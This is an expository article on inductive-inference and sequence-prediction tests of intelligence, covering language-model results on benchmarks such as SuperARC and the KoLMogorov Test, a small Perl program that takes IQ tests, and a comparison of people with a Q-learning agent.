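The transformers failed on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times as long as those in training, while LSTMs performed better. An examiner who stopped at symbol 256 would have missed the failure. This shows in practice why a finite run can't confirm next-value success.

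### Ordinary language models on artificial sequences

Most language models learn from human writing, but they can predict some artificial sources well. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested them on sources that move at random between hidden states. Each state produces symbols with its own probabilities, so a good predictor has to estimate the current state from noisy evidence. The models' accuracy approached the theoretical optimum on a varied set of these sources. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reports that the predictions improve as the prompt grows and often beat those of classical methods given the same data. Researchers don't yet agree on how the models make these predictions.

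The results for exact rules are less favourable. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* reports tests of 26 versions of openly available models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters. The sequences, made of the digits 0, 1 and 2, came from a class of 177,591 programs: constants, repeating blocks of two to five digits, and rules that calculate each digit from the previous one or two.

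The language models were compared with a simple rule that counts how often each digit has appeared. A mixture of predictors that gives this rule a tenth of its weight can never have a total log loss more than 3.32 bits above the rule's. After 24 digits, the best language model's loss was 4.5 bits above the rule's, the median was 36.5 bits above and the worst was 128 bits above. Over 256 digits, the gap levelled off at 7 to 13 bits for the three models closest to the 3.32-bit limit, while it kept growing for others.

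Part of this loss comes from the models giving probability to symbols that cannot appear, rather than from failing to find the rule. The counting rule gives probability only to the three possible digits. A model that always puts 70 per cent on the right digit and 30 per cent on other symbols ranks the right digit first every time, yet it loses about 12 bits over 24 digits.

Ebtekar and colleagues see preliminary evidence that the most advanced AI systems roughly approximate Solomonoff induction. The results from the 26 models don't settle whether this is true, because those models are smaller than the most advanced systems and answered without reasoning first. The results from the three models that ended up a constant distance behind the counting rule are even compatible with a mixture that gives the rule a smaller weight.

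### Models of 2026 compared with an exact answer

Ozelim and Zenil (2026), in *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, calculated the ideal predictions exactly for a very small programming language. Its five instructions move left or right along a tape, flip a bit, and begin or end a loop. They ran all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions and gave shorter programs more weight. They then tested 105 language model setups on two tasks, with models from 0.8 billion parameters to the most advanced commercial systems.

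In the induction task, the model sees what a hidden program outputs for various inputs and has to predict its output for a new one. In the continuation task, which is closer to an ordinary sequence test, a program's output appears one symbol at a time. Before each symbol, the model gives probabilities for 0, 1 and the end of the output.

The best models answered up to 92 per cent of queries correctly, and larger models were generally more accurate. But in 45 of the 46 setups that made probabilities available, the model's probabilities were further from the ideal than those of a predictor that always assigns a third each to 0, 1 and "end". Larger models were no closer to the ideal. In the continuation task, predictions improved late in the sequence but didn't converge on the ideal.

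These results are compatible, because a model can make the right guess with far too much confidence. The researchers also didn't tell the models which language the programs came from or how the programs were weighted. Ozelim and Zenil accept that a gap therefore doesn't prove faulty reasoning, and say the models still need to be tested with information about the language.

Another result doesn't depend on probabilities. As the models saw more examples, they switched from a right answer to a wrong one about half as often as they switched from wrong to right. The ideal predictor made one such switch for every nine in the other direction, and it always returned to the right answer. Switching to a wrong answer lowers next-value success.

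Wording questions in ordinary language can make it easier for models to draw on their training. On C-test ONE, where the questions are worded this way, the strongest models solved nearly all the easiest items.

### Asking for a program instead of the next symbol

An examiner can also ask a model to write down the rule. Yoran, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The KoLMogorov Test*, gave models a whole sequence and asked for the shortest program that prints it. Some sequences came from sound recordings, human DNA and Wikipedia. Others were synthetic, made by random programs that combine simple steps such as counting up by threes, reversing a list or interleaving two lists. The table shows how often a model's program printed the sequence correctly:

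| Sequences | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 (405 billion parameters) | SeqCoder-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio, 16-bit | 69.5% | 35.6% | about 0% |
| Audio, 8-bit | 36.4% | 15.0% | about 0% |
| Audio, summary features | 83.8% | 29.6% | about 0% |
| DNA | 50.3% | 24.8% | about 0% |
| Wikipedia text | 54.2% | 6.5% | about 0% |
| Synthetic | 44.7% | 33.3% | 92.5% |

GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models. They are also a poor measure of how well the models find rules. In the samples of correct programs that the researchers inspected, more than 95 per cent of those for natural data simply contained the sequence and printed it, compared with about 20 per cent of those for synthetic data. GPT-4o's high score on audio features therefore mostly shows that it can copy accurately.

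Longer sequences contain more evidence about the rule, but they are harder to reproduce exactly. Llama's accuracy on 8-bit audio fell from 47 per cent with 16 numbers to 14 per cent with 128. Over the same range, the space saved by the compression program gzip rose from 3 per cent to 38 per cent. An agent's score can therefore fall with length on a test of exact reproduction, even when a prediction test would show that it is learning.

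### SuperARC

SuperARC also asks for a rule. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues, who include Ozelim and Zenil, published it in *Nature Communications* in 2026 as a test for artificial superintelligence. It uses 100 binary and 90 integer sequences, all short. The model has to give a formula that reproduces the sequence, and the researchers sort the answers into four types:

1. A correct formula that neither lists the symbols nor gives their positions.
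2. A correct answer that gives the positions of the 1s, such as "1 at places 2, 5 and 9".
3. A correct answer that lists the sequence.
4. A wrong answer.

If ρ₁, ρ₂ and ρ₃ are the shares of the three correct types, the score is

φ = δ₁ρ₁ + δ₂ρ₂/10 + δ₃ρ₃/100

Each δ measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the answers of that type compress the sequences. For each answer, the researchers divide the estimated complexity of the sequence by that of the formula and apply tanh to keep the result below 1. They then average the results for that type.

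The complexity estimates come from the researchers' own method, called CTM/BDM. It runs a very large number of small programs and counts a short sequence as complex if few of them print it. It splits a longer sequence into blocks and adds up the complexities of the distinct blocks, plus a small amount for repeats.

The ranking uses only the binary sequences. These are some of the results:

| System | Other formula | Positions | List | Wrong | Score |
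|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTM/BDM | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.000 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.042 |
| o1-mini | 0% | 64% | 0% | 36% | 0.034 |
| Claude 3.7 | 0% | 81% | 0% | 19% | 0.033 |
| Claude 3.5 | 6% | 14% | 0% | 80% | 0.033 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.008 |
| GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.000 |

Every language model with a score above zero dates from early 2025 or before. The late-2025 models in the paper's table, such as GPT-5.2, gave no correct answers. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues interpret this as a decline in basic reasoning. That is hard to believe, since the much weaker GPT-4o mini got every answer right by listing the symbols. The newer models may have tried to find real formulas and failed, or the short prompt may not have made clear what counted as an answer. Neither explanation would mean they had lost the ability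 to reproduce a short string.

SuperARC also includes a direct prediction task, in which three numerical forecasting models predicted the last digit of binary sequences. On sequences that are simple for their length, such as 010101..., Lag-Llama was right 70 per cent of the time, while TimeGPT-1 and Chronos barely reached the 50 per cent expected from guessing. These models normally forecast quantities such as sales or temperatures, so we can't tell from their results how a general language model would do.

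### What the SuperARC score rewards

CTM/BDM's perfect score doesn't allow a fair comparison with other systems, because the method defines the complexity of the sequences and its store of small programs also supplies the formulas. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues acknowledge that it excels "by design". A better comparison would use sequences from another source and judge every system by how well it predicts symbols it hasn't seen.

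The main score is based only on symbols the examinee has already seen. "Alternate 0 and 1" and "alternate 0 and 1 for twelve places, then print only 1s" both reproduce 010101010101, so both count as correct, although they predict different next symbols. The second formula loses only some credit for compression because it is longer. Hernández-Orallo's objection about rival continuations applies here, and applies even more to predicting the last digit, where an examinee with a defensible rival rule gets no credit.

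The scoring formula mainly penalises listing. A model that reproduces every sequence by listing it can score at most 0.01, while one that finds good formulas for 2 per cent of the sequences and gets the rest wrong can score almost 0.02. The researchers penalise listing because a list can't predict anything beyond its last symbol, which is a sensible objection when the sequence has a rule.

But some of SuperARC's binary sequences are random. Listing the digits is close to the shortest description of a typical random string, and a test based on Kolmogorov complexity should give full credit for recognising this. Giving the positions of the 1s can also compress a string, for example when it is long and contains a single 1.

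GPT-4.5 reproduced every sequence, but in a form that can earn at most 0.1, and it scored 0.042. The score is evidence that the model didn't offer more general formulas in response to this prompt. It doesn't show that the model was 4 per cent as good at prediction as the researchers' method, or that it couldn't have predicted the next symbol.

### Memorised sequences

Models did better on SuperARC when it included integer sequences. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues think the models had memorised familiar sequences together with their formulas, so they left integers out of the ranking. Memorisation can help, since just looking up sequences in the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a searchable catalogue, solved 11 of the 38 IQ-test items given to SeqSolver, two more than Maple or Mathematica solved.

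However, each term of an integer sequence also gives more evidence about the rule than a binary symbol does. Six binary symbols can fit many rules, while 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, 36 strongly suggests the squares. Models might therefore find better formulas for integer sequences even if they had never seen them before. An examiner could isolate the effect of familiarity by comparing models' results on famous integer sequences with their results on new ones that have equally complicated rules.

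Binary items may also have appeared in a model's training data. There are only 4,096 binary strings of 12 symbols, and a large training set probably contains most of them. It is less likely to contain each string next to a formula for it, which gives a test that asks for formulas some protection against memorization. But SuperARC's full list of sequences is public, so developers could train future models on the answers.

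Using new sequences is a better defence against memorisation. Yoran and colleagues point out that an examiner can generate an almost unlimited number of synthetic sequences and make them longer if models start to memorise them. A model is very unlikely to have seen a particular long sequence together with the program that generates it.

A model can still train on sequences from the test's generator. SeqCoder-8B trained on a million synthetic sequences with their programs, then solved 92.5 per cent of new ones from the same generator and almost none of the natural sequences. It had learned which steps the generator uses rather than memorising the test items. Testing how a model handles unfamiliar rules therefore requires a new generator as well as new sequences.

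Log loss can help detect memorised items. A model that gives each digit from 0 to 9 equal probability loses about 166 bits on 50 digits. If a model loses only 6 bits on the first 50 digits of π, it assigned that whole string a probability of 1/64 in advance. No ordinary programming language has a 6-bit program for π, so the model had almost certainly memorised the digits.

The examiner can also replace the symbols using a secret code, for instance by swapping the ten digits at random, and test the model on both versions. A repeating block still follows an equally simple rule, so a model that learns from the prompt should do about equally well on both. A model that recognises the digits of π only in their original form will do much worse on the coded version. The method works less well for arithmetic rules, because "add 2 each time" becomes harder to see when the digits no longer have their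 usual values.

Hernández-Orallo objects to SuperARC treating shared cultural knowledge as contamination, and C-test ONE deliberately includes items that require it. A model that recognises the English monarchs in a sequence is using knowledge that the test is meant to include. If the model has already seen the item and its answer, the result shows only that it remembers them.

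## Whether a high score shows general intelligence

A high score directly shows only that an examinee can predict sequences like those in the test, even if it has never seen the items before. The designers of inductive inference tests hoped to measure the general ability to learn and solve problems, which is much broader. Two experiments that some of them worked on gave them reason to doubt that a high score shows this ability. In one, a short program with no general abilities scored close to the human average on IQ tests. In the other, a simple learning program did as well as university staff on an interactive test based on the same theory as the C-test.

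### Why induction might be central to intelligence

One objection to the Turing test is that a machine could pass it by looking up its replies in a table. Legg and Hutter point out that this objection applies to any test that considers only outward behaviour, which includes sequence tests. But no table can cover infinitely many sequences, and even short sequences would require an impractically large one. To have a guess ready at every step of every binary sequence of 100 symbols, a table would need an entry for each possible beginning, about 10³⁰ in all. A machine that does well on new sequences of this length must therefore be working out its guesses rather than looking them up.

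This argument rules out a complete table but not a short list of tricks for the most common kinds of sequence, which is a much more practical way to get a high score. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, distinguishes the two and argues that the table in this thought experiment has to be exhaustive.

Induction also draws on other abilities. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe mention memory, for storing and retrieving observations and possible rules, and deduction, for checking whether a rule fits the observations. Someone who sees 3, 5, 9, 17 might guess the rule "double and subtract 1". To check it, they have to remember the earlier terms and work out that the rule gives 5 after 3, 9 after 5 and 17 after 9.

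In *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests*, Sanghi and Dowe (2003) call induction perhaps the most important ability that IQ tests assess. They argue that people regard Newton, Darwin and Einstein as great thinkers mainly because of the theories they inferred. This is good reason to think great scientists need induction, but it doesn't show that everyone who is good at letter series has a great scientist's other abilities.

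Mahoney (1999), in *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence*, claims that compressing text optimally is harder than passing the Turing test. Legg and Hutter explain that a machine fails the Turing test when it gives a reply that would be improbable for a person, and that a program that compresses dialogue extremely well must estimate accurately how probable each reply is. They add that critics doubt that a powerful compressor would easily become a general artificial intelligence.

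Language models have since weakened this criticism. They are first trained to predict text, and they can converse, write programs and solve many other problems. But predicting human text requires knowledge of everything people write about, while continuing a letter series requires little more than knowing the alphabet. Success with text is therefore much better evidence of general ability than success with letter series.

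### Necessary and sufficient signs

*Can machine intelligence be measured in the same way as human intelligence?* (Besold, Hernández-Orallo and Schmid, 2015) distinguishes between necessary and sufficient tests of intelligence. Passing is necessary if every intelligent examinee passes, and sufficient if every examinee who passes is intelligent. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe describe inductive ability as necessary for intelligence, though possibly not sufficient.

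Even if the ability is necessary for general intelligence, passing a particular test of it may not be. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2013) gives the example of Kate Allatt, who had locked-in syndrome. Others assumed she was in a vegetative state until someone realised she could spell out words by blinking. She would have failed any test that required typed answers.

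A high score can be useful evidence of general ability without proving it. The strength of the evidence depends on how many examinees without general ability also score high. Suppose 20 out of 100 people have high general ability, and 16 of them get a high score, along with 8 of the other 80. A high scorer then has a two-thirds chance of having high general ability. If 76 programs written only to solve series also take the same test and all score high, the chance that a randomly picked high scorer has high general ability falls to 16 per cent.

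### A small program that takes IQ tests

Sanghi and Dowe's program, about 960 lines of Perl code, shows how easy it is to write such an examinee. *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) describes it as a third-year student project that took a quarter of a semester's work.

The program looks for keywords to identify the type of question. For example, "insert", "what" or "which" together with "number" or "series" suggests a number series. It then tries a short list of rules, including adding or multiplying by a fixed number, squares, cubes and Fibonacci sequences, in which each term is the sum of the previous two. The list also includes some combinations, such as adding 2 to the sum of the previous two terms, which gives 32 as the next term in 0, 1, 3, 6, 11, 19.

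For word puzzles, the program searches a list of 25,143 words. One example in the paper, "wi..nt", asks for letters that complete the first word and start the second. The search could return "se" (wise, sent), "re" (wire, rent) or "de" (wide, dent), so this item wouldn't meet the C-test's standard of a single defensible answer.

Sanghi and Dowe list several other common types of question that the program couldn't yet handle, such as number grids, pictures and finding the odd one out. When they couldn't present a multiple-choice question with n options to the program, they gave the program 1/n of a mark, the average result of guessing. They also had to reformat most of the questions by hand, for instance changing "wi..nt" to "2-wi-nt".

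The program took twelve tests:

| Test | Program's score | Stated human average |
|---|---|---|
| A.C.E. | 108 | 100 |
| Eight tests by the psychologist Hans Eysenck | 95 to 112.5 | 90–110 |
| Testedich.de | 84 | 100 |
| A test from Norway | 60 | 100 |
| I.Q. Test Labs | 59 | 80–120 |

The program averaged 96.3 over the twelve tests, but this was largely due to Eysenck's tests, on which it averaged 105.5, compared with 78 on the other four. It did well on tests that focus on mathematics and patterns, and badly on those that require language and general knowledge. The result shows that a high score on some tests isn't sufficient evidence of intelligence in a machine, but it doesn't show that the program could match an average person on IQ tests in general.

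### Can new items keep narrow programs out?

One reply is that the programmers shouldn't know the questions in advance. In 2011 Douglas Detterman, the editor of the journal *Intelligence*, challenged AI researchers to have their systems take IQ tests. The harder version of the challenge barred programmers from preparing for particular kinds of test. In their 2012 paper, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo answer that the Perl program had already passed tests it hadn't seen before, because most IQ tests use the same few types of question.

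Testers could also keep choosing tasks that current machines fail, an approach Dowe and Hernández-Orallo compare to a CAPTCHA, the distorted text that websites use to keep out automated programs. A CAPTCHA may separate people from machines for a few years, but it doesn't measure the intelligence of either.

Generating items from theory doesn't necessarily stop the program from scoring well either. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo report that it solved some highly complex C-test items and could score slightly better overall than people, though they give no figures. The items covered only difficulties 7 to 14, a range chosen to suit people.

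Any program that relies on a fixed list of tricks would fail a test with a wider variety of rules. Its programmer could replace the list with a search through all short programs, a slow but general way to find patterns. The program would still only be able to predict sequences. A high score on new sequences can show that an examinee isn't limited to a few kinds of rule, but not that it can do other kinds of task.

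Legg and Hutter note that IQ tests assume the examinee isn't just a collection of specialised algorithms for answering IQ questions. That assumption is usually safe for a person, or even an ape, but not for a computer.

### Prediction without action

Legg and Hutter object to the C-test because success in the real world takes more than being an "insightful spectator". In a sequence test, the examinee's guesses don't affect the next symbol. Researchers call such a task passive, as opposed to an active task, in which the examinee's actions affect what happens next.

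Suppose an examinee presses one of two buttons in each of ten rounds. Pressing A earns 1 point, but neither button earns anything afterwards. Pressing B earns nothing the first time and 1 point every time after that. An examinee that plans ahead presses B in every round and finishes with 9 points. One that always chooses the larger immediate reward presses A first and finishes with 1 point, even if it knows what each button does.

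A defender of sequence tests can reply that planning is largely prediction, because an examinee that predicts the results of every course of action only has to choose the best one. The theoretical agent AIXI extends Solomonoff induction in this way. But a good predictor still needs an efficient way to search, because the number of courses of action grows quickly. Choosing one of two buttons in each of ten rounds already gives 1,024 possibilities. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe say that active tasks also require more perception and selective attention than the C-test does.

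But active tasks are harder to rate. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe describe one that is simple unless the examinee makes one particular series of choices, which leads to a complicated part. With ten choices between two actions, someone acting at random would miss that part 1,023 times out of 1,024. The task's description is complex, but almost everyone would find the task easy. Many other tasks are useless because the examinee's actions don't affect the reward.

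### People against a simple learning program

The anYnt project (for "anytime universal intelligence") tried to turn this theory into a practical interactive test. In *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues gave a simplified version of the test to 20 people and a learning program.

The examinee moves between cells, which people see as coloured squares. Two characters called Good and Evil move through the same cells. Good leaves rewards and Evil leaves penalties, so the examinee should try to be where Good is and avoid Evil. The examinee isn't told which is which, and their symbols give no hint.

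Good and Evil repeat a fixed list of moves, such as 2, 0, 1, 2, 1, 0, 2, 0, 0. Each number stands for a connection out of a cell, and 0 means staying put. An examinee that finds the list can predict the next move, as in a test with a repeating block of symbols, but it also has to find a way to the right cell.

Each test had seven exercises, each with 3 to 9 cells and 20 to 80 moves. The 350 moves were meant to take a person about 20 minutes. The score was the average reward per move, on a scale from −1 to 1, and random moves would earn 0 on average.

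The people were PhD students, researchers and teachers from a university department, aged 20 to 50. The program used Q-learning, a standard method of learning from rewards. It keeps a table with an estimated value for every move in every arrangement of the characters. After each move, the program shifts that move's value 5 per cent of the way towards a target, which is the reward just received plus 0.35 times the best value for the new arrangement. It doesn't store earlier positions, so it can't represent the list of moves itself.

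Each of the 20 tests went to one person and to the program:

| | People | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.237 | 0.259 |
| Standard deviation | 0.150 | 0.122 |
| Correlation of reward with complexity | −0.26 | −0.44 |

The program's small lead wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.51). The published statistics imply a 95 per cent confidence interval from a lead of about 0.05 for people to a lead of about 0.09 for the program. The experiment therefore makes a large human lead on this test unlikely, but it doesn't show that people and the program were equally good.

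The researchers measured complexity by compressing the list of moves. Both people and the program earned less when the list was more complex, as the theory predicts. Someone who saw only the people's results, or only the program's, might have concluded that the test worked. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues conclude that a test can be valid for people and for machines separately and still fail to place them on a common scale.

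### What the researchers made of the result

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues describe Q-learning as not very intelligent and attribute its score to the test not being general enough. They also acknowledge that they helped the program by choosing its two settings, the 5 per cent and the 0.35, from 400 combinations tried on similar tasks.

They doubt that a longer or harder test would have put people ahead of Q-learning, because people already found some of the patterns very difficult and Q-learning usually improves with many more moves. They attribute the result mainly to the universal distribution giving too much weight to very simple patterns. They recommend tasks in which examinees build on earlier knowledge and deal with others who react to them.

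*The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone* adds that people couldn't use what they learned in one exercise to do better in the next. It also suggests that the environments were small enough for the program's table. This fits the smallest exercise, where the characters have 18 possible arrangements, better than the largest, where they have 648 and the examinee has only 80 moves. A short repeating list would use only some of those arrangements, though.

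The researchers rejected the test as a measure of intelligence because its results contradicted what they already believed about people and Q-learning. They had planned this comparison in advance. The master's thesis from the project, Insa Cabrera (2011), *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales*, states that its purpose was to check whether the scores matched the expected difference in intelligence. The check is reasonable, but it means that the researchers ultimately relied on their expectations, rather than the mathematical theory, to decide what counts as intelligence. The check also can't be used when nobody knows in advance which of two examinees is more intelligent, which is when a test would be most useful.

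### Correlations among people and among machines

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists explain this with a general factor, g. A test has a high g loading if its results correlate strongly with g. Charles Spearman argued that any task can be used to measure intelligence if it correlates with g. Series completion has a high g loading, which is a good reason to use it with people.

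Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012) argue that this reason doesn't apply to machines. A correlation is measured in a population, and there is no standard population of machines. Someone can write a program that fails easy items and solves hard ones, or one that solves only series. Besold and colleagues give the example of reaction time, which correlates with intelligence in people but would be weak evidence of intelligence in a computer.

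Computing item difficulty from theory avoids part of the problem, but it doesn't show that an examinee who solves hard items can do anything else. The examiner still needs results on other tasks to show that.

Hernández-Orallo reports a rank correlation of 0.76 between language models' ability on C-test ONE and their scores on Epoch's index of other benchmarks. This is a good reason to expect a new language model with a high score to be capable in other ways. But language models have similar designs and training, so the correlation provides little evidence about a program written only for sequences, just as correlations among people provided little evidence about the Perl program.

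### What a common scale would require

To compare a person, an animal and a machine, the examiner has to give them the same task in a form each can use. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013) call this form the interface and say it shouldn't add or hide information about the task. For example, replacing each letter with a different colour would turn the series a, d, g, j into four colours. The code is one-to-one, but someone who doesn't know it can no longer use alphabetical order. Giving them a table of the colours would restore the information, but they would have to do extra work at every step.

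Dowe and Hernández-Orallo therefore want a universal test to vary the interface, speed and reward, and to use the examinee's best result. This would help with animals that do badly because the picture or reward doesn't suit them. The examiner would have to confirm the best result on new items, because one interface can come out ahead by luck even if they all suit the examinee equally well.

Scores have to predict the same things for each kind of examinee. Using the same task, as the anYnt experiment did, isn't enough. Suppose people, monkeys and programs that all score 50 take the same new learning task. If the people and monkeys need about 20 attempts to learn it and the programs need 500, a score of 50 doesn't mean the same for all three. Before treating the scale as a common measure of general intelligence, an examiner would need similar predictions to hold at several levels of ability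 and for many tasks, each with a fair interface.

### How the designers narrowed their claims

In 1998 Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado defined intelligence as the ability to compress information in a way that explains it. By 2000, Hernández-Orallo had proposed adding tests of other abilities. After the Perl program, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe accepted that the C-test might cover only part of intelligence.

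In response to the anYnt result, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo wrote in 2013 that the prototype "does not measure intelligence properly", though they still considered it universal in the sense that different kinds of examinee could take it. Besold and colleagues, including Hernández-Orallo, later raised serious doubts about whether passing human intelligence tests is either necessary or sufficient for machine intelligence.

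Hernández-Orallo presents C-test ONE as a useful way to rank models and the first in a planned series of broader tests. Its items combine recalling facts with transforming them, which Hernández-Orallo relates roughly to crystallised intelligence (using existing knowledge) and fluid intelligence (dealing with new problems). The test gives a single ability score, so two models can score the same even if one relies mostly on what it remembers and the other on working out new rules.
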